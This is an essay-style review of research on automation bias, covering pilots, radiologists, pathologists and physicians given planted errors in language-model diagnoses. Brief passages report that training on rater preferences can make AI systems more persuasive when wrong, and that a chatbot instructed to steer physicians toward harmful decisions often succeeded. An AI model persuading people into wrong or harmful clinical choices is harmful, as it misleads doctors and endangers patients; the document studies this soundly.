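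### Project Alpha

Project Alpha, a hoax by the stage magician James Randi, demonstrated that scientific training does not teach people to catch a cheat. In 1979 Washington University in St. Louis received $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers, directed by the physicist Peter Phillips. Randi sent two young magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to pose as psychics. He also sent Phillips a list of precautions against trickery and offered to help, but the laboratory did not accept his offer at first.

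Shaw and Edwards appeared to bend metal and read the contents of sealed envelopes with their minds. By Randi's account, their methods were simple. They switched the labels on spoons, so that a spoon seemed to have changed shape since the researchers measured it. They opened envelopes by removing the staples, which they later put back through the same holes. After other researchers criticised the experiments, the laboratory tightened its controls and the feats largely stopped. Randi revealed the hoax in 1983.

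The researchers could measure a spoon accurately, but the measurements were useless if someone had switched the labels. Physicists normally study materials that do not try to fool them, whereas magicians learn what an audience watches and overlooks. Project Alpha was a single case and Randi chose the target, so it does not show that physicists are easier to deceive than other people. Ordinary experimental discipline also worked well once the researchers took the possibility of cheating into account.

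The NASD researchers also distinguished knowing a subject from knowing how deception works. They thought the most plausible explanation of their result was that financial knowledge helps people choose among honest offers but does little to protect them from a fraudster's persuasion. They compared teaching only the mechanics of investing to teaching poker players the hands without mentioning bluffing. They counted 1,103 uses of influence tactics in 128 transcripts of fraudulent sales calls, almost nine per call. The most common were offering the prospect of wealth, making the offer seem scarce, and claiming to represent a known business.

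None of the eight finance questions tested whether people could recognise these tactics. The researchers had drafted questions with sample pitches but cut them to shorten the survey, so their explanation remained untested. Recognising the tactics might not be enough to identify a fraud, because honest sellers use most of them too. Home shopping channels, for example, show countdown clocks and crossed-out higher prices for products that they do deliver.

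### Errors without a deceiver

A fraudster knows that the offer is false, chooses whom to approach and hides whatever would expose it. An AI system that gives the wrong dose of a drug usually does none of this. Knowing how deception works is therefore less helpful for spotting the AI's error, since there may be no demand for money, deadline or request for secrecy to arouse suspicion.

Subject knowledge should help more against a chatbot's accidental errors than against fraud, because nobody has arranged the evidence to hide the errors. A doctor who doubts a chatbot's suggested dose can look it up in a reference book. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a much weaker check, like consulting a fraudster's own website.

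Exposure causes almost the same problem with AI systems. A programmer who uses one all day will see more wrong answers than someone who tries it once a week, and may accept more of them in total even while accepting a much smaller share. A collection of stories about experts whom AI systems misled has the same weakness as a list of fraud victims, because it leaves out the errors that experts caught.

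Fraud is a closer comparison when someone deliberately uses an AI system to deceive, or instructs it to argue for a falsehood, as Jones and colleagues did in their experiments. It may also be a closer comparison when nobody intends to mislead the user. Developers train many systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who cannot spot an error may prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct but clumsy one. Training can then make the system more persuasive when it is wrong.

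## Pilots, radiologists and pathologists using automated aids

Long before doctors began using language models for advice, researchers tested how professionals respond when an automated aid is wrong. Most of these aids gave an alert, a category or a number and could not provide arguments for it, so the tests show whether skilled people catch wrong output that comes with little or no persuasion.

### A false engine fire

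In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which display most flight information on screens (*Automation Bias*). In simulated flights, the pilots could make commission errors by acting on wrong alerts, or omission errors by missing problems that no alert flagged.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the pilots were reminded that they could check five other indicators to determine whether an engine was on fire. The alerting system then falsely signaled an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

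The pilots may have had reasons other than blind faith in the computer. Aviation Today points out that a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that they have missed something, rather than that the system is wrong. Ignoring a real fire would also usually be a worse mistake than shutting down a healthy engine. But the pilots could have checked the other indicators before deciding whether to obey the alert.

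Almost everyone made the error, so flight experience can't have made much difference to this event. We can't tell from this whether pilots are better than untrained people at catching a false alert, because no untrained people flew the same flights. The nearest comparison is an experiment with 80 undergraduates that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

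Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges were always accurate. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

On average, the students thought the aid's announcements and instructions were about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it too often, so their reliance on the aid did not match their trust in it, as in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

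We can't conclude from the two studies that pilots overrely on automation more than students do, because a single urgent fire alert is very different from a series of gauge readings. The pilots may also have had good reasons to act quickly.

### Attention and familiar patterns

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes the bias that experts share with novices largely to attention. People become complacent, meaning they monitor an automated system too little, when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who is busy with the radio and the route has little attention left for a system that normally works, and may never look at the other fire indicators.

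Skitka distinguishes two possible explanations of commission errors. People may act without looking for other information, or they may notice it and discount it in favour of the automated aid. Expertise should help more in the second case, where experts can better judge how much to trust each source, than in the first, where they don't compare sources at all.

Experts may also learn the wrong habits from experience. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, contrasts judging the physical world with checking electronic displays. A novice pilot calculates when to start descending, while an experienced one may look out of the window and judge that the moment "looks right". This quick recognition works well for runways and clouds but less well for displays, where a number can mean different things in different modes and the pilot has to check step by step that the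 readings are consistent with each other.

Mosier describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and set the control to "−33". But the aircraft was in a different mode, in which that setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and it hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The pilots had given the instruction themselves rather than following bad advice. They needed to notice that the mode did not match their plan, which is a different skill from judging a descent by eye.

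This argument is based on accidents and theory and doesn't compare novices with experts. Pilots can also learn how automated systems go wrong, and Mosier counts this knowledge as part of the skill needed in modern cockpits. Still, the argument would explain why thousands of hours of flying might do little to help someone catch a false alert.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

A mammography experiment is a better test of whether experience helps, because radiologists with different levels of experience did the same task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the remaining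 40.

The table combines their accuracy figures with the group sizes and average experience reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammography | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
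| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Almost 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience therefore reduced the drop in accuracy by over a third. An extra eight months of experience made little difference, which suggests that useful resistance to wrong suggestions takes years to develop.

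The most experienced radiologists were better than the least experienced at rejecting wrong suggestions and no worse at accepting right ones. Anyone who gave a wrong rating after a right suggestion must have rejected that suggestion, and this underreliance was about 20% in the least experienced group and 18% in the most experienced.

Overreliance is harder to calculate. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion may have followed it or chosen another wrong category, so the proportions of wrong ratings in these cases (80%, 75% and 55%) are upper limits on overreliance. Dratsch and colleagues also measured bias directly and found that the least experienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high significantly more than either of the other groups. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other groups.

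The experiment had no condition without AI suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. So we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread anyway, or whether they would have done better overall without the system.

Someone who accepted every suggestion would get 28 of the 40 mammograms in the main set right, or 70%. If the accuracy rates in the table apply to this set, the three groups of radiologists scored about 62%, 64% and 71%. Only the most experienced group did at least as well as the system they were supposed to check, and only just. If the system were right more than 72% of the time and they still accepted and corrected suggestions at the same rates, they would score worse than it did. But they would probably follow a better system more often, and a hospital is unlikely to want one that is wrong in 30% of cases.

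The least experienced radiologists seem to have known that they were weak at rating mammograms. They gave their own skills a median of 2 out of 10 and the system's accuracy a median of 9. The system was right for 38 of the 50 mammograms, so they had reason to value its suggestions, but they followed them too often. They erred more by overrating the system than by overrating themselves. Modesty about one's own ability therefore doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance, because modest people may still defer to bad advice.

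Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to affect the less experienced radiologists in particular, and was surprised that they affected even the highly experienced ones. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, he suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment did not test any of these measures. The most experienced group had only five people, so the size of the benefit from experience is uncertain.

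### Pathologists under time pressure

A more recent experiment recorded professionals' estimates before they saw the AI output. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then assessed the same images again at least two weeks later with the help of an AI system. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

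The researchers used a real system, so they did not choose its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With its help, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when there was one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted overturned judgments using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. Participants moved across the threshold to agree with the AI system in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

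The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI system was right and those where the participant was already wrong. Wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgment in either situation, so the rate doesn't show how often pathologists accepted the system's errors. If, for example, the participant had started out right and the system had been wrong in 100 of the 560 cases, participants would have given up their correct judgment in 38% of those cases.

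But some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI. Estimating cell percentages by eye is imprecise, and a person who says 24% one day may say 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no control group that repeated the task unaided, which would have shown how often this happens.

Time pressure didn't make reversals more frequent, with 19 in each condition. It did seem to make them worse. The average error in these cases was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Participants also moved their estimates further towards the AI system's when they had less time. The researchers measured this as

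reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

where each term is an estimated percentage. A person who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 25% scores 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. Someone who adopts the AI estimate completely scores 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

More experienced participants relied on the system less. The score fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), or 0.18 from the lowest category to the highest. But the score does not distinguish good advice from bad, so an experienced pathologist with a low score may be resisting errors or ignoring useful corrections, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. The mammography experiment is better evidence that experience protects people because it reports results for right and wrong suggestions separately.

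Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI system, while those who were more confident with the system's help relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when the system was available. A professional's confidence may therefore come partly from the system, so it is a poor reason to skip checking the system's output.

### Unrealistic tasks and participants

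Other studies of professionals have found little or no automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their outputs or converse with users. They suggest that much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in participants and tasks.

Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. These workers did things like predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, in which they had no stake and no particular knowledge. Another two studies used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their normal work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Of the seven studies in which experts did tasks from their own work, three found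 much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. (Ziadeh and Knoche say that nine studies found bias, but their breakdown adds up to ten.)

Their explanation is that people who gain nothing from being accurate do as little as they can, and accepting the AI system's answer is the easiest option. This is plausible for online workers, who often try to finish as many tasks as possible, so we should be wary of using results from these workers to estimate how often a doctor accepts wrong advice at work.

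That explanation does not fit the pilots or the radiologists as well. Both groups did tasks from their own profession and still often followed wrong output. They may have taken more risks than usual because no passenger or patient could come to harm. Rosbach and colleagues raise a similar concern about their experiment, which left out patients' clinical background and may have led pathologists to work less carefully. Even so, doing a task from one's own work is not enough to prevent automation bias.

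The comparison also mixes several differences. Online workers usually know less than experts and have less reason to care. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a highlighted area on a scan. If motivation explains the results, paying novices for accuracy might protect them as well as training would. The mammography experiment gives some reason to think knowledge matters too, because all the participants were radiologists doing the same task, and the most experienced were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

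Some of the studies that found no bias may have missed it. Experts are hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small, and testing a few clinicians on a few errors provides little evidence either way. The choice of measure can also make bias look weak, as with the pathologists' 7%. The order of events may also matter, since Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

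An experiment could separate these explanations by paying some of the experts and some of the lay people for accuracy on the same task. Making the task more realistic would not necessarily reduce the bias, because professionals at work have more reason to be careful but also more cases to get through and more interruptions. Dratsch thinks automation bias could become a concern in mammography screening because the work is so repetitive and standardised.

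## Physicians trained in AI literacy and given wrong diagnoses

A chatbot can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis, unlike the automated aids in the experiments with pilots, radiologists and pathologists. Those reasons might persuade a doctor who would have questioned the diagnosis without them. Teaching doctors how language models fail is an obvious defence. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with doctors who had already received such teaching. It was published in NEJM AI and, as a preprint, under the title *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

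### Six cases and three planted errors

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, were offered the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

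*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the wrong diagnoses. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI recommended a diagnosis of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves, and cited an electromyogram (a test of electrical activity in the muscles) whose results the physicians had never been given. A physician could have caught this by looking for the results in the case description.

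Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Under the plan registered in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Accurate advice | Errors in three cases | Simple gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) |
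|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they cover all six cases, and the second group's advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had accurate advice, the gap on the other three was twice the average. For the top diagnosis, that would be about 29 points, or 37 using the adjusted figure. Physicians who were offered a wrong recommendation would still have named the right diagnosis 54% to 62% of the time.

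Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If wrong advice had no effect on the remaining 30%, the loss among those who consulted it was about 41 to 52 points. These rough estimates come from groups of only 22 people, but they suggest that reading a wrong recommendation caused a large loss.

### No untrained group

The trial shows that wrong advice still did harm after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training reduced that harm, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost more than the 14 points that trained physicians lost on the reasoning score, the same number, or fewer. It's plausible that the training increased the harm, since a course that includes practice in writing prompts could make physicians readier to consult a chatbot, or too sure that they would notice its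 mistakes.

To find out whether training protects physicians from flawed AI advice, researchers would have to randomise both the training and the errors, which makes four groups. The benefit of training would be the gap in performance between accurate and flawed advice among untrained physicians, minus the same gap among trained ones. Estimating that difference as precisely as this trial estimated a single gap would take about four times as many people, or roughly 176 physicians. It would also help to test what the trained physicians had learned, because neither finishing a course nor rating oneself highly on a questionnaire guarantees AI literacy.

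A follow-up trial by the same team showed that trained physicians could still do better, though it also lacked an untrained group. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy. The researchers averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

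The cues may not have made the physicians better at judging advice, since a red light marked which advice to doubt. The physicians may have relied on a second automated aid to correct the first. This works when the second aid is right, and planted errors are probably easy for it to catch because the other models did not help produce them. A model's own errors may be harder to flag if the other models tend to make them too.

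### No group working without AI

Both groups in the 2025 trial had access to AI recommendations, so the 14-point gap is between physicians given flawed advice and those given accurate advice. It doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than none, because physicians with flawed advice may only have missed out on the help the others received.

An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests how large that help can be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training worked through up to six cases, either with a language model or with only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 71.4% and the others scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

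If accurate advice also added 27.5 points in the later trial, its physicians would have scored about 57% without AI (84.9 − 27.5). The flawed-advice group scored an estimated 57% to 62% on the three cases with planted errors, using the same doubling as before. On these assumptions, physicians given a wrong recommendation scored about the same as they would have without AI, and the three accurate recommendations raised their overall score well above that level.

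We shouldn't rely on this calculation, because the benefit of AI varies so much between trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If accurate advice raised scores by only 2 points in the Qazi trial, physicians who saw the planted errors did far worse than they would have with no AI.

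Wrong advice can be worse than none. Bihorac describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, of 457 American clinicians who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. Unlike the Qazi trial, this study measured unaided accuracy, but its AI model gave predictions rather than arguments.

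### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors had harmed performance by causing automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the effect need not be automation bias. A doctor who reads an incorrect referral letter or hears a colleague's mistaken opinion may also make the wrong diagnosis.

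The myasthenia gravis case supports the objection. A physician who accepted ALS without rereading the case would have shown automation bias. Another might have weighed all the symptoms carefully but believed that the electromyogram was real. That physician would have reasoned from a false premise, and might have done the same if a colleague had mentioned the test. Both would have overrelied on the AI system, but their scores in the trial wouldn't show the difference.

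Researchers could decide between the explanations by giving physicians the same wrong advice and telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague. A larger fall in scores with the AI label would be evidence of automation bias, while an equal fall would mean that the physicians had shown no special deference to machines. Researchers could also include a group that received no advice, to measure how much harm the wrong information did under either label, and record what the physicians looked up, to see whether they had checked it.

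Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an experiment of this kind with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, some of it inaccurate, and the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried, which supports Zwaan and colleagues' reading. However, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and physicians may now regard AI advice differently.

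Teaching doctors about language models should help most if they defer to machines in particular. If any wrong suggestion misleads them, it may be more useful to have them commit to a diagnosis before they see the suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers some support for this, reporting that physicians in experiments on skin disease deferred more to AI advice when they saw it first.

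The trial also doesn't show that fluent argument made the errors more damaging, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses without the supporting reasons. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Conversation may add to the danger. In an experiment reported in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot instructed to steer physicians towards harmful decisions often succeeded, and clinical experience didn't clearly protect them.

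### When the evidence contradicts the system

The physicians in Pakistan had to find errors without learning how their patients fared. At work, doctors often see whether a treatment succeeds, which might teach them when a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people, recruited through the research-participant website Prolific, who said they worked as doctors.

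Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was wrong, because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with treatment and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the treatment had no effect.

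At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with treatment minus the recovery rate without it.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
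| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions helped make the classification look right. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others, so on average about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 14 of the others would recover. Anyone who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would think the system had predicted well. The physicians also left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw little of what happened to them without the drug.

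That can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30 patients in each category would recover with or without treatment. The physicians left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and could have noticed that most of them recovered anyway. They still rated the useless treatment at 47 for these patients and 68 for the others.

Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the system's reliability, and they did so once, after the last patient. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who gave higher ratings did not follow the classification significantly more closely in their treatment decisions.

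The same researchers had found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, which suggests that medical training offers little protection in this task. The comparison is loose, because the earlier participants were not told explicitly that the classification came from an AI system. Vinas and colleagues also did not test whether the classification influenced the two groups differently, so physicians could have been somewhat more or less influenced than the public.

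The disease was invented, so the physicians could not use their knowledge of real diseases, which is the main way domain expertise should help. Following the classification may also have been reasonable at first, because nobody had told them the system was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But the physicians rated effectiveness after seeing 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted the classification, which gave them such a reason. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with more training in clinical research might be readier to challenge such a classification, but they did not test this.

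## Doctors, medical students and the public judging skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues, unlike Vinas and colleagues, tested people on real diseases, using photographs of skin. A language model's explanations misled members of the public but not primary care physicians, and medical students deferred to the AI system more than physicians did. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

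This study is among the best evidence that domain expertise protects people from persuasive errors, because it included wrong AI output, unaided answers, and less expert people doing the same task as the experts. But the physicians' resistance is less certain than it looks, mainly because so few of their unaided diagnoses were right.

### Two tasks and four kinds of explanation

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They first studied a short guide to the warning signs, such as an irregular border. Each person judged 12 images with the help of an AI system that was wrong about two of them.

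In the other, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs and ranked up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the images showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI system was right about 80% of the time. The researchers also gave this task to 320 medical students.

Everyone saw the AI system's diagnosis and how confident it was. Some people saw only that, while others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the system, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which did not make the diagnosis, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the image and the system's diagnosis and asked for reasons, so it justified wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

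The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI output. Some participants answered first, then saw the output and could revise their answer. Others saw the output together with the image, then reconsidered their answer after the output disappeared. The researchers randomly assigned both the order and the type of explanation.

### Lay people and the language model's reasons

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI system's help. Nearly all the improvement came from moles they would otherwise have mistaken for melanomas. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

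The effect depended on whether the system was right, and was largest when the language model explained the diagnosis. In its account of the published version, the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same figures for language-model explanations, rounded to 13% and 21%.

| Lay people | Diagnosis only | With a language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | +8.6 | +13.4 |
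| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Estimated share of mistakes that right advice corrected | 28% | 44% |
| Estimated share of right answers that wrong advice overturned | 21% | 30% |

The last two rows assume that people were right about 70% of the time before they saw the AI output, both when the output was right and when it was wrong. Per 100 images, wrong advice could therefore overturn 70 right answers, while right advice could correct only 30 mistakes, which is why the loss from wrong advice looks so much larger than the gain from right advice. On this estimate, people were more willing to follow right advice than wrong advice, and the explanations made them more willing to follow both.

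If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, the overall effect of its advice with explanations is

13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

percentage points. At the 83% accuracy in the experiment this comes to a gain of about 7.7 points, and the break-even point is a system that is right 61% of the time. Explanations beat a bare diagnosis as long as the system is right more than about 58% of the time. So lay people could do better with explanations on average, even though the explanations made each of the system's errors more harmful. The average also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, which a patient would not.

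The quality of an explanation mattered less than it should have. Three dermatologists rated the language model's explanations, the heat maps and the similar images. When the system was right but its supporting material was rated poor, lay people gained about 9 to 11 points more from the explanations than from the heat maps or similar images. The explanations rarely invented anything. In one case, the system mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation noted that one half of the mole did not match the other. This sounds like a good reason to someone who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign. Wrong advice with an explanation also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

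### Physicians with little to lose

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, whichever kind of explanation came with it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind, while non-experts may use the explanation to form an opinion.

However, the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was usually wrong. Without AI, their top diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, and one of their three diagnoses was right for 16.1%. This doesn't mean they were worse than the lay people, who could get half their answers right by guessing between melanoma and mole. The physicians had to name one of hundreds of diseases from a single photograph, without an examination or medical history.

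The physicians' accuracy was so low that it could not fall much further (a floor effect). If they had accepted every wrong suggestion, it would have fallen by about 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for lay people. Lay people gave up right answers about 30% of the time after reading explanations. At that rate, the physicians' accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points (0.30 × 11.5).

The experiment was too small to detect such a change reliably. The 153 physicians saw a total of about 380 wrong suggestions. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have diagnosed about 44 of those cases correctly without help. Only about a quarter of the physicians read language-model explanations, which leaves about 11 cases, and fewer if we count only physicians who answered before seeing the AI output. The finding that persuasive explanations didn't mislead physicians therefore depends on whether they kept about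 ten correct diagnoses.

Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the overreliance that could have occurred. Suppose a physician mistakes Lyme disease for ringworm, then changes the answer to eczema after reading the AI system's diagnosis. The physician has accepted a wrong output, but accuracy stays the same because the first answer was also wrong. Almost nine in ten of the physicians' first answers were wrong, so most of their overreliance would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

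The floor can also hide good judgment. A physician who correctly rejects the system's diagnosis of eczema but cannot identify Lyme disease is still marked wrong. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the physicians were much more resistant than the lay people or barely more resistant. Counting how often participants replaced their own diagnosis with the system's wrong one would be more informative, and this is possible for everyone who answered before seeing the AI output.

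The physicians were cautious about correct advice too. Their top-diagnosis accuracy rose by 21.5 points to about 33%, but copying the system every time would have given them about 80%. They often seem to have added the system's diagnosis lower on their list, since the share of images with a correct diagnosis among their three rose to about 60%. This may be sensible for a doctor who has only a photograph and can order tests, but it is underreliance if only the top diagnosis matters.

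Explanations in words helped the physicians least, raising top-diagnosis accuracy by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a bare diagnosis, although the difference could be chance. The explanations may still have given physicians a better idea of how well they were doing. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with language-model explanations.

### Physicians compared with students

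The comparison with medical students matters more than the one with lay people, because the students did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every image that the AI system got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Both differences remained after adjusting for factors including age, years of experience and scores on a short reasoning test.

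But people can be "deferential" in this sense without following the AI system. Each participant saw only two or three images on which it was wrong. Someone who ignores the system and is right with probability *a* will get all *k* of these images wrong with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*. For a physician with 11.5% accuracy, that is 78% with two images and 69% with three, or about 74% on average. If students were right 8% of the time, their average would be about 81%. So even if nobody had looked at the AI output, the students would appear about 7 percentage points more deferential than the physicians, which is roughly the difference in the study.

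The 8% is only an illustration, but the students probably knew less than the physicians, and a small difference in skill would be enough. The same problem affects another finding Zewe reports, that the most deferential users performed worst without AI. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI output, compared with 72.5% for the others. People who are right more often are more likely to be right on at least one case the system gets wrong, so we would expect some difference even if everyone gave the system's advice the same weight.

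Xu and colleagues also report that students relied on the system more than physicians did, as measured by changes in their accuracy, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is better evidence that expertise helps, because a floor effect would not explain why the students were misled more. If they began with fewer right answers than the physicians, wrong advice had less room to lower their accuracy.

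Columbia DBMI claims that resilience rose directly with clinical experience, but the study's adjusted figures don't show a steady rise. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the share of deferential participants was 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years. It was only 4 points lower among those with 5 to 10 years and 3 points lower among those with more than 20, and both of these differences could be due to chance. Recruitment may have added some noise to the data, since at least one person in the physician sample gave an age under 18.

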